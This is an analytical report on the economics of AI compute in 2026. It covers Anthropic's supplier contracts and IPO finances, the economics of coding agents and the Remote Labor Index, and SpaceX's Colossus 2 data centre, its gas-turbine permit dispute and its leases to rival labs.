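In 2026, Anthropic announced agreements for up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom, which helps Google design its TPU chips. Anthropic describes Amazon as its main cloud provider and training partner, but it also trains and runs Claude on TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. Engineers have to adapt their software to each kind of chip. This lets Anthropic use whichever chips suit a job or are available, and makes it harder for any supplier to force bad terms on it. According to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Anthropic told investors that the software for distributing work among the different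 chips took years of significant investment.

These are the main contracts that Anthropic disclosed between September and November:

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom, for TPU systems | $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only after a default |
| Google Cloud | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | No, it must pay any shortfall |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Through 2029 | Mostly, at 90 days' notice |
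| Amazon | $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | No, similar terms to Google's |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Microsoft |

The Google contract comes to about $16.5 billion a year. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, quotes the contract's central condition: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." Google can therefore build data centers knowing that Anthropic will pay for them whether it needs them or not. Google also gains if Anthropic does badly against Google's own Gemini models. It would then have both the customers and the contract payments, as long as Anthropic could still pay.

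Anthropic wants to depend less on its competitors. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, other companies find the land and power and run the data centers, and Anthropic leases the capacity from them. It still needs to borrow money for the chips. Epoch AI explains that large investors provide the capital, while Broadcom and Google take on part of the risk to make Anthropic's future payments more dependable. Broadcom could provide up to $42 billion of financing, which would expose it to the same kind of risk as Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio.

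### Can Anthropic afford $895 billion?

Anthropic's commitments come to about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. It expects to spend about half of that, $447.5 billion, before 2031 and most of the rest by 2045. The first $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026.

At the end of September, Anthropic's customers had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of future revenue, a fifth of what Anthropic owes in the following year. Many of its largest customers have no long-term contract. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that a slowdown in demand would put heavy pressure on Anthropic's profit margins.

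However, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, compared with $75 billion for SpaceX in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The proceeds exceed the entire first year of commitments.

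A rough test is to ask how long this money, roughly $225 billion, would last if revenue stopped growing. Sacra estimates that annualized revenue was $80 billion at the end of October. Costs other than compute and the donation charge were about $23 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. The commitments average about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. Anthropic would then be short by $12 billion in the first year and $59 billion a year after that, or about $204 billion in total. It could just about meet its commitments until 2031, with almost nothing left for the other half.

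So a year or two of slow growth would probably not ruin Anthropic. Losing customers would be far more dangerous. If its revenue fell by half and stayed there, the same money would last less than three years, or somewhat longer if Anthropic cancelled the flexible part of its SpaceX lease.

Anthropic needs more customers to comfortably pay $116 billion a year for compute. If it spent 58 cents of every dollar of revenue on compute, as it did in the third quarter, it would need $200 billion in revenue a year, two and a half times its October rate. At the second quarter's 48 cents, it would need about $240 billion.

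### Coding as the first automated job

Coding tools have driven much of Anthropic's growth. The company released Claude Code in February 2025. It is an agent, meaning that it carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. A programmer might ask it to fix a fault in an online shop, and it would then typically:

1. search the project's files and read the ones that seem relevant
2. change the code
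3. run the project's tests and read any error messages
4. repeat the last two steps until the tests pass, then hand the changes to the programmer for review

Programming was a natural place to start. The work consists almost entirely of text, and automatic tests can show the agent whether its changes work. The same tests are well suited to reinforcement learning. Programmers are also expensive, and they like trying new tools.

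An agent uses far more tokens than a chatbot because the model has to process the growing record of its work at every step. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, averaging 60,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens each. That is 3 million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens in total. Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Opus 5.5, so the task would cost $13 at full price. Most of the input repeats what the model has already processed, and Anthropic charges less for that. If 95% of the input is billed at a tenth of the normal price, the task would cost about $2.70.

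If a programmer would have needed two hours to fix the fault, the employer saves $150 in wages by spending that $2.70. A short chatbot exchange, with 500 input tokens and 500 output tokens, would cost about 1.2 cents on the same model. The agent's task therefore brings Anthropic more than 200 times as much revenue, which helps explain how its sales could grow so much faster than its number of users.

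Anthropic earned 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 from usage charges and the other 21% from subscriptions. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year. They spent an average of $2.2 million and accounted for 74% of revenue, while about 40 million smaller customers spent an average of about $230. Net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much.

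Anthropic's customer base has some weaknesses. The five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue, and the company estimates that 5% to 7% came from customers who were breaking its rules, income it would lose if it enforced those rules.

Claude Code had only a short lead over its rivals. OpenAI released its coding agent, Codex, in April 2025 and a cloud version in May. Google has a competing product, Antigravity. The coding startup Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on an open-weight model from Moonshot, so it no longer has to send all its customers' work to Anthropic or OpenAI. Many companies pay for several agents and move work between them as new models come out.

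This may partly explain why Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47% in the third quarter. Mowshowitz thinks the company went through a rough patch in which users disliked several versions of Opus, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions claims that people use less AI over the summer. He expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter.

Anthropic can also lose customers by entering their markets. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic introduced Claude for Legal. Labs will keep facing this problem if they want to sell finished work rather than models for other companies to build on.

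### The Remote Labor Index

Coding tests don't show whether a model can do the other jobs in a $30 trillion market. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes closer to showing this. They collected 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete, in fields such as game development, architecture, data analysis and video animation. The projects had taken more than 6,000 hours and cost over $140,000 in total. Half had cost $200 or more.

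An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer and has to produce the finished work. Human judges then decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least equal to the freelancer's, and they give no partial credit.

In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, more than 16 times the earlier best, and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

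This is the strongest evidence for the labour argument, because the projects are real and the results are judged against a professional's work. But it covers only jobs that a client can describe in advance and one freelancer can finish alone. Most employees also have to deal with colleagues, work out what their manager wants and remember what happened last month.

A success rate of 41.3% also doesn't mean that a client would pay 41.3% of the freelancer's price, because someone has to check every result. Suppose the job would cost $200 from a freelancer and checking the agent's attempt takes $40 of the client's time. If the attempt fails, the client hires the freelancer anyway. The most that the client should pay for an attempt is then:

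**maximum price = success rate × $200 − $40**

| Success rate | Expected saving on the freelancer | Most the client should pay the lab |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $5 | Nothing |
| 21% | $42 | $2 |
| 41.3% | $83 | $43 |
| 80% | $160 | $120 |

At a success rate below 20%, the agent would be useless to this client even if it were free. Doubling the rate from about 21% to 41% makes the agent about twenty times as valuable. A client who knew which jobs the agent was good at could do better at any success rate. But the general pattern, that value rises faster than the success rate, helps explain why labs spend so much to improve a model that is already good.

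### More code, but not much more software

Even when an agent does a task well, the employer may gain less than the amount of work suggests. Two 2026 studies examined programmers, who have used these tools the most.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled. The share that the company later had to undo did not rise, so the extra changes were apparently no worse than the earlier ones. But developers can also meet such a target by splitting one large change into two small ones, which a count of pull requests would not reveal.

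According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

One explanation for the gap is that writing code is only part of making software. Someone also has to decide what to build, review the changes, test the product with users and fix what goes wrong. If AI speeds up only the coding, the overall gain follows a rule that computer engineers call Amdahl's law:

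**overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f / s)**

Here f is the share of the work that consists of writing code, and s is how many times faster the coding becomes. A 180% increase makes s equal to 2.8. If coding is 36% of the work, the overall speed-up is 1.3, which matches the 30% rise in releases. Even with instant coding, such a company could release only 56% more software, because the other 64% of the work would take as long as before. (The 180% is the top of the range that the researchers found, so the real share may be different.)

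This limits what customers should pay. For the programmer who costs $150,000 a year, a 180% increase in output would be worth up to $270,000. A 30% increase is worth up to $45,000, and less if nobody wants the additional software. Even so, $45,000 is nearly 19 times the price of Anthropic's $2,400 plan. Employers can therefore afford to spend much more on coding agents than the price of a subscription, as some heavy users already do, but far less than they could justify by counting lines of code.

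The flat downloads are the more troubling result for the labs, because they may mean that the world already has most of the apps it wants. Noahpinion's *How much more software do we really need?* argues that we probably need a lot more, but not necessarily the kinds that have made money so far. Much of the new code may also go into internal tools, which can benefit a company without being released for download.

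The labs' best response is to automate the remaining steps too. An agent that can review code, test a product and work out what customers want would raise f, the share of the work that AI speeds up, and the overall gain would grow quickly. If AI made 80% of the work 2.8 times as fast, output would roughly double. Anthropic has started selling products for security review, documents and design, but its revenue so far comes mainly from the part of the job that is easiest to check.

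### Will competition take the profits?

Even if AI replaces a great deal of paid work, employers might keep most of the savings, because labs would compete for their business by cutting prices. The economist Brad DeLong argues this in *Is Anthropic Making Money?*, writing that "the moats are shallow", meaning that nothing stops rivals from offering a nearly equivalent model. He compares the business to airlines, which carry huge numbers of people but have rarely made much money. DeLong admits that he once made the same argument about Google and Facebook and was very wrong.

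Open-weight models make the threat more serious. Any company with enough chips can run one, so customers can choose the cheapest host. A Fortune article (2026) estimates that these models are pushing inference prices down by 30% to 50% a year. Brunicki, who supports the labour argument, also thinks Anthropic could lose much of the market to specialised models built on cheaper open ones. By June 2026, some companies were rethinking their AI spending and trying cheaper models, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

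Anthropic's accounts give a first measure of this pressure. The company told investors that contract discounts and lower prices on new models had reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. At the old prices, revenue would have been about $17.6 billion instead of $17.0 billion. The cuts therefore averaged 3.4% over the quarter, or about 13% over a year at that rate.

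Prices for open-weight models have fallen much faster. Customers evidently still pay extra for the best model, or for one their staff already know how to use. Anthropic also sells a range of models, from Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens to Fable 5.1 at $10, so it can offer a cheaper model to customers who would otherwise leave.

The usual reply to the competition argument is that lower prices bring in more work. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls this the Jevons paradox, after the 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. A company might use an agent only for urgent faults at $13, but have it check every change its programmers make at $1.

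The third quarter supports this reply. At constant prices, Anthropic's revenue would have grown by 52%, so usage grew about fifteen times as much as prices fell. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. If prices fell by 30% to 50% a year instead, usage would have to grow by 9% to 19% every quarter to keep revenue level, and Anthropic's usage is now growing much faster than that.

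But the quarter also came during a shortage of compute, when labs could barely serve their existing customers and so had little reason to cut prices. Anthropic's expensive short-term deals result from the same shortage. The gigawatts of capacity that every large developer has ordered will eventually arrive, and a lab with idle chips and fixed payments will accept almost any price that covers the cost of electricity.

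Investors seem to expect Anthropic to avoid this. The company had proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026) but sold the shares at $83. They opened at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*) and closed the first day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). That price valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion, or 22 times its annualized revenue.

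A buyer who thinks a mature company is worth 25 times its annual profit would need Anthropic to make $70 billion a year. In the third quarter, its adjusted operating profit, before share-based pay and the donation charge, was 15% of revenue, or about $10 billion a year. At that margin, Anthropic would need around $470 billion of annual revenue to make $70 billion. At a 35% margin, it would need $200 billion, which is also roughly what it needs to pay for the compute it has already ordered.

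## Colossus 2, its gas turbines and its tenants

SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic and also trains the competing Grok models. It can spare the chips because of Colossus 2, its second site in Memphis and the largest known AI data center. xAI started building the site in March 2025 for its own models. By the third quarter of 2026, rent from other AI companies had helped turn a business that lost $6.4 billion in 2025 into a slightly profitable one.

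### From a warehouse to 1.2 gigawatts

As with Colossus 1, xAI saved time by starting with an existing building. On March 7, 2025, it bought a million-square-foot warehouse in Memphis and 100 adjacent acres. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, counted 119 chillers on the site by August 22, enough to cool about 200 megawatts. They calculated that xAI had done in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months, though those companies also had to construct the building.

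Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* and its later Epoch AI ranking of the largest sites give these estimates:

| Date | Computing power (H100e) | IT power | Estimated cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 19, 2025 | 278,000 | 239 MW | $9.1 billion |
| April 6, 2026 | 556,000 | 490 MW | $18.6 billion |
| June 15, 2026 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | $35.8 billion |
| Late November 2026 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | About $47 billion |
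| February 25, 2027 (projected in August) | 1,824,000 | 1,531 MW | $58.0 billion |

(The November cost assumes the same $38 million per megawatt as in June.)

The site therefore has about 45% more computing power than Abilene. AI data centers typically draw 60% to 80% of their capacity, according to Epoch AI, so the site's average electricity use is lower than the capacity listed in the table.

SpaceX reported in its share prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that it brought the first 110,000 chips online in 91 days and the next 110,000 in 64. The 91 days can't cover the whole job, because 226 days passed between the purchase of the warehouse and the date Epoch AI gives for the first cluster. That is still much faster than the roughly two years SpaceX says a new 100-megawatt data center normally takes.

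### Why Musk's numbers are different

Musk usually counts chips rather than H100 equivalents (H100e), and each Blackwell chip at Colossus 2 equals about 2.5 H100e. Some figures therefore look as if they agree when they don't. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* reports roughly 550,000 Blackwells at the site in the spring of 2026, and Epoch AI estimates 556,000 H100e for April, which is only about 220,000 Blackwells.

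In September, SpaceXAI planned to add 660,000 GPUs by the end of the year, for a total of about 1.44 million (*Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, Morales, 2026). That implies it already had about 780,000. This roughly fits Epoch AI's estimates for the two Memphis sites, which total about 670,000 chips in June and 810,000 in late November. But unless many of the new chips are at sites that Epoch AI doesn't count here, SpaceXAI would have to add about 630,000 in December to reach 1.44 million, more than it has installed at Colossus 2 since the site opened.

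Installed chips may also not be in use. SpaceX reports a measure called Nameplate Compute Draw, which multiplies the number of installed GPUs by the power each would need. It reached 1.0 gigawatt for the two sites together in March 2026. SpaceX says in its prospectus that this "does not represent actual power consumption or utilization". In January, satellite images had shown cooling equipment for only 350 megawatts, according to the Russian news site ServerNews in *SpaceX/xAI построит четвёртый ЦОД в Мемфисе и избавится от «нелегальных» газовых турбин* (2026).

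Epoch AI's figures are probably the better guide to what is running, but they aren't fully independent, because the chip counts come from SpaceX's prospectus. Epoch AI uses satellite images to check whether the site had enough cooling and power for those chips. For June, it found enough cooling for about 850 megawatts and enough generation for about 900, both slightly below its estimate of 946.

### Power from across the state line

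Utilities had told xAI that it would take years to supply its first cluster. For Colossus 2, the company decided to make its own electricity. It had met opposition to gas turbines in Memphis, so in mid-2025 it bought a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, just over the border. Gas turbines there supply the data center in Tennessee through power lines that the company built.

xAI rented most of the early turbines, which came on trailers. One supplier, Solaris Energy Infrastructure, had committed 1,140 megawatts to xAI by September 2025, two-thirds of its order book. SpaceX later agreed to buy mobile turbines for about $2 billion, and signed contracts for another $925 million of turbines through 2029.

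Cleanview estimates that an AI data center can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, according to Gaffney (2026), in *SpaceXAI’s Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash*. At that rate, a year's delay to the 946 megawatts that Colossus 2 had in June would have cost $9 billion to $11 billion in revenue, at least three times as much as the turbines.

Batteries smooth out rapid swings in demand, as they do at Colossus 1. They matter more here because the site has no grid connection to absorb a surplus or cover a shortfall. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* describes a July 2026 satellite image showing 720 Tesla Megapacks. At one to two megawatts each, the range implied by Cleanview's figures for Colossus 1, they could briefly supply 0.7 to 1.4 gigawatts.

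SpaceXAI plans to replace the mobile turbines with a permanent plant of 41 turbines with a total capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts. That won't be enough, because with cooling and other overheads, 1,246 megawatts of IT power needs a supply of roughly 1.5 to 1.7 gigawatts at full load, and the site is still growing.

The rest may come from the grid. On November 29, 2026, Musk wrote that SpaceX was connecting Colossus 2 to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the region's federal utility, at 500,000 volts, which he said would add almost a gigawatt. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) found no confirmation from TVA, whose board had approved only "more than 100 megawatts" in August. SpaceXAI has to build the lines and transformers itself, and nobody has published a completion date.

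If Musk is right, the permanent plant and the grid together would supply about 2.2 gigawatts, enough to power everything Epoch AI expects on the site by February. If TVA supplies only 100 megawatts, SpaceXAI will have to keep some mobile turbines, find other generators or run fewer chips.

### The permit dispute

The argument over turbines began at Colossus 1. Mobile generators arrived there in June 2024, but TVA did not approve xAI's request for 150 megawatts of grid power until that November. The site's permit covered 15 turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 at the peak. xAI removed most of them as its grid supply grew to 300 megawatts, and 12 remained in May 2026.

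xAI did not have to wait for a permit in Southaven because the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality treats turbines on trailers as mobile equipment, which can run for up to a year without one. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents local opponents, argues that federal law counts a turbine as stationary if it can't move under its own power. On that reading, xAI needed a Clean Air Act permit before it switched on the turbines. The Environmental Protection Agency had already found that xAI was breaking federal law, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*.

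The number of turbines kept rising, and outsiders kept finding out late:

| Date | Mobile turbines in Southaven | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 18 | Cleanview |
| Late 2025 | 27 | Cleanview |
| April 2026 | 33 | The groups that sued |
| Shortly afterwards | 46 | State regulator |
| Mid-May 2026 | 59 | Cleanview, from satellite images |
| July 2026 | 69 | State regulator |

On March 10, 2026, the state's permit board voted unanimously to allow the 41 permanent turbines. On April 9, the NAACP announced an appeal and called the site "essentially a personal power plant" (NAACP, 2026). It also sued over the mobile turbines that month, with lawyers from the Southern Environmental Law Center and Earthjustice. In May, it asked the court for an emergency order to shut the mobile turbines down. SpaceXAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them.

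In June, the US Department of Justice intervened on the company's side and asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that cutting off the power would threaten AI innovation and national security. A Pentagon official told the court that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models that could support national security work. The government was also a customer, having awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025.

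SpaceXAI agreed with the state regulator at the end of July to remove all 69 temporary turbines within a year, according to Nguyen (2026), in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*. This gives the company time to bring in permanent replacements. Some of the temporary turbines could still be running about two years after the first arrived under a one-year exemption.

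After a hearing on November 9 and 10, the board upheld the permanent plant's permit against a challenge, according to Ireland's *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven* (2026). That month the state also released details of penalties against SpaceXAI for starting construction in Southaven without water permits, according to Daily Press' *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* (2026). SpaceX had told investors it might have to pay up to $6.1 million, less than two hours of its AI division's third-quarter revenue.

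The company built first, and regulators then gave it permission or time, so it mostly got what it wanted. A rival that had waited for its permit would have lost at least eight months.

### Exhaust, noise and jobs

The opponents' best evidence on pollution is xAI's own application for the 41 turbines. In it, the company estimated that the turbines could emit over 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, plus more than 1,300 tons of other harmful pollutants, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*. The greenhouse gases would roughly equal the annual emissions of 1.2 million cars. A University of Tennessee study also linked earlier turbine use to more air pollution in Greater Memphis, according to a summary by Particle News.

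Civil rights groups also object to the location. *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that about 94% of Tennessee residents within five miles of the site are Black. The exhaust stays in Southaven and South Memphis, although customers all over the world benefit from Grok and Claude.

Residents complain most often about the noise, which reaches homes less than half a mile away. Taylor Logsdon, who lives nearby with her husband and children, told Gaffney that the noise keeps the children awake at night. Their mortgage is about $500 a month, and she doesn't think they could afford to move. The company built a $7 million sound wall, but Gaffney could still hear a constant drone like an aircraft taking off.

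A state official replied that no nearby residents would face unhealthy pollution levels, and the regulator said the permit met state and federal standards. After the March vote, the company promised "lasting economic growth, job creation and technology leadership in Mississippi" (Mississippi Free Press, 2026). SpaceX also says it will pay for any grid upgrades its data centers need, so that households don't have to, and that it cleans and recycles water. Southaven's mayor, Darren Musselwhite, supports the investment and said in November 2025 that the company had assured him it would fix any noise problems within days. Mississippi Today (2026) reported that the humming was still audible just before a public hearing in February, where hundreds of people turned out to oppose the plant.

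The pollution figures show what the permanent plant could emit, not what people have breathed, and the University of Tennessee study covered earlier turbines, so neither proves that the Southaven turbines have made anyone ill. But the official's assurance came with the permit for the permanent plant. The mobile turbines had a larger total capacity, 1,775 megawatts by July, and the state let them start without the review that a permit requires.

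### SpaceX becomes a landlord

SpaceX completed its purchase of xAI on February 2, 2026. xAI had needed an owner with more money. In 2025, the AI business, which includes the social network X, had revenue of $3.2 billion, an operating loss of $6.4 billion and capital expenditure of $12.7 billion. The SpaceX division that runs Starlink, its satellite internet service, made a profit of only $4.4 billion, so most of the money for Colossus 2 had to come from investors. In June 2026, SpaceX raised $75 billion by selling shares and borrowed another $25 billion through bonds.

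Lenders soon had doubts. By August, the bonds due in 2056 traded at 90.7 cents on the dollar, according to Tunguz (2026).

In May, Anthropic agreed to rent about 325,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower payments in the first May and June. After the first three months, either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Anthropic took all of Colossus 1, which has about 230,000 chips, so the other 95,000 or so must be at Colossus 2.

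Robonomics' *SpaceX*, an analysis of the prospectus, reports that Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* also lists as users the US government, the startup Reflection and the coding company Cursor, which SpaceX then agreed to buy.

These are high rents. Anthropic pays about $5.30 per chip-hour and Google about $11.50. Most of Anthropic's chips are older, so it is fairer to compare prices by computing power. Anthropic then pays around $3.30 per H100e-hour and Google $4.50, assuming Google's chips are all Blackwells. Both are well above the typical $2 for an H100. The tenants paid more to avoid waiting, since SpaceX had a large stock of chips ready during a shortage.

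The leases changed the AI division's accounts within two quarters:

| Billions of dollars | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.20 | 0.82 | 2.56 | 7.56 |
| Operating profit or loss | −6.36 | −2.47 | −1.26 | 0.43 |
| Capital expenditure | 12.7 | 7.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 |

New leases supplied $1.6 billion of the second quarter's revenue, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). By the third quarter, the division's revenue had passed Starlink's (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). At their full rates, the Anthropic and Google leases alone would bring in $6.5 billion a quarter.

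Anthropic appears to have rented more since. The terms in SpaceX's June prospectus come to about $45 billion over three years, but in the autumn Anthropic disclosed a maximum of $120.5 billion through 2029. Spread evenly, that maximum would be around $3 billion a month.

The operating profit of $431 million in the third quarter doesn't show that the business pays for itself, because depreciation spreads most of the $16.4 billion spent that quarter over later years. If 55% went on equipment that lasts five years and the rest on buildings and power that last 15, that spending will add almost $0.6 billion to expenses each quarter for the first five years, more than the third-quarter profit. SpaceX has to find tenants for the new capacity, or earn more from Grok, to keep its profit from falling.

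Peers calculated in *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises* that SpaceX as a whole burned $16 billion in the second quarter, about twice its revenue. The AI division spent $40 billion on capital expenditure in the first three quarters of 2026, more than half of what SpaceX raised from selling shares.

### Did the site repay itself in under a month?

Before the share sale, Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reported that SpaceX could recover the cost of its AI infrastructure in less than a month. An early draft of the prospectus included a line, later deleted, that put the cost of the first two clusters at Colossus 2 at $2.7 million per megawatt. SpaceX says those clusters have 430 megawatts of computing equipment, so they cost about $1.2 billion in total, slightly less than the $1.25 billion Anthropic pays SpaceX each month.

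The division is correct, but it uses the wrong inputs. The final prospectus describes its low figures as "data center construction costs", and $2.7 million per megawatt is far too little to include chips. A megawatt of IT power at Colossus 2 supports about 465 Blackwells. If $2.7 million covered them, each chip would cost less than $6,000 even if the building, cooling and electrical equipment were free. Epoch AI's estimate, which includes the chips, is $38 million per megawatt.

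The rent doesn't match the cost either. Most of Anthropic's $1.25 billion pays for Colossus 1, a different site with its own cost. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts that at $12.9 billion. The 95,000 chips at Colossus 2 are about 22% of those running there in June, so their share of the $35.8 billion is $7.7 billion. The equipment that Anthropic rents therefore cost about $20.6 billion, and the payback period is:

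**payback period = cost of the leased equipment / (monthly rent − monthly running costs)**

Electricity, staff, repairs and insurance would cost about $40 million a month at the rates assumed earlier for a $40 billion site. Mobile turbines may raise that figure, but even doubling it would add less than a month.

| Calculation | Cost | Monthly income | Payback period |
|---|---|---|---|
| The press claim | $1.2 billion | $1.25 billion | Under 1 month |
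| The same two clusters, including chips | $18.6 billion | $1.25 billion | 15 months |
| The equipment Anthropic rents, after running costs | $20.6 billion | $1.21 billion | 17 months |
| The same, with an 8% annual return for investors | $20.6 billion | $1.21 billion | 18 months |
| The same, if rent fell to $2 per H100e-hour | $20.6 billion | $0.71 billion | 32 months |

The payback period reported in the press is therefore too short by a factor of almost twenty. Eighteen months is still a very quick payback for equipment that might last five years. If Anthropic pays the full rent until May 2029, SpaceX will collect about twice what the equipment cost.

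This calculation leaves out taxes and the lower rent in the first two months. It may also leave out the turbines, which would add at most two or three months. A bigger omission is the risk that Anthropic leaves. When it signed the lease, SpaceX could count on only about six months of payments, covering the first three months and 90 days' notice. Those payments would total at most $7.5 billion, a little over a third of the cost. After that, SpaceX would have to find another tenant or use the chips itself, and by the end of 2027 the H100s in Colossus 1 will be more than three years old.

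### What renting to a rival says about owning compute

Musk built Colossus 1 to overtake OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but twenty months after it opened, he rented all of it to Anthropic. Morningstar takes the deal as proof that the chips are valuable whether or not Grok succeeds. It argues that if Grok were SpaceX's main advantage, Anthropic would be "the last company renting the servers that train it".

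The revenue figures support this interpretation. Excluding the new leases, the AI division brought in just under $1 billion in the second quarter, including revenue from Grok and advertising on X. Anthropic alone now pays SpaceX more than that every month. It can afford to because it earned $1.72 for every dollar it spent on compute in the third quarter. The same chips earn more running Claude than running Grok, so SpaceX gains by renting them out, even to a competitor.

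xAI's reported utilisation of 11% made the choice easier. A company that keeps its chips busy a third as much as its rivals gives up less when it rents them out.

SpaceX hasn't given up on its own models, however. Based on the June figures, the two leases covered 57% of its computing power in Memphis. That left about 235,000 Blackwells at Colossus 2, which had more than twice the computing power of all of Colossus 1. The prospectus says SpaceX was training Grok 5 there, and that the leases let it take capacity back if its own projects need it. Musk called the Anthropic agreement "a short-term deal".

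The notice period is therefore a risk for Anthropic too. Musk could withdraw 325,000 chips on three months' notice, perhaps when Grok became good enough to take Anthropic's customers. Anthropic would then have to turn customers away or pay even more for compute elsewhere. Owning chips protects a lab from this, which is one reason Anthropic is leasing capacity under its own control through Anthropic Direct.

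The leases suggest that scaling requires compute, but that compute is easier to buy than the ability to use it well. Anthropic didn't own a cluster like Colossus, but once it had customers, it could rent one within weeks. SpaceX would have kept all of its compute if that had been the scarcest resource.

But the rents are high only because chips are scarce, and SpaceX is doing as much as anyone to end the shortage. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) reports that SpaceX has 3.6 gigawatts under construction and plans to build about 13 gigawatts in 2027. It calls the plan possible and identifies sites for more than 9 gigawatts. If SpaceX bought the chips for all 13 at Colossus 2's cost per megawatt, it would spend about $490 billion. Even at a rent of $2 per H100e-hour, it could recover that in under three years, but only if it found tenants for nearly all the capacity.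 Its largest tenant has already ordered at least ten gigawatts from other companies.

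## Compute and results at the five largest labs

Anthropic runs Claude on chips owned by Amazon, Google, SpaceX and others, so the number of chips a company owns is a poor guide to how much compute its lab has. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of how much compute the five largest labs use for research, training and inference, regardless of who owns the chips. For Google and Meta, it tried to count only the chips used by Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs.

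| Lab | December 2024 (million H100e) | December 2025 (million H100e) | 90% range for December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

Every lab's compute grew at least roughly threefold in a year, and Anthropic's grew almost sixfold. OpenAI probably had the most compute at the end of 2025, but the range of estimates for DeepMind is so wide that it could have been well ahead of OpenAI or behind Anthropic.

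### How Epoch AI counts the chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its total compute over time, reporting 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert these figures into chips. Because OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia hardware, Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chip types as Nvidia's sales. It then calculates how many chips of each type the power could run and adds up their peak speeds. As a check, Epoch AI divided OpenAI's 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion by typical rental prices and got 1.64 million H100 equivalents, close to the power-based estimate.

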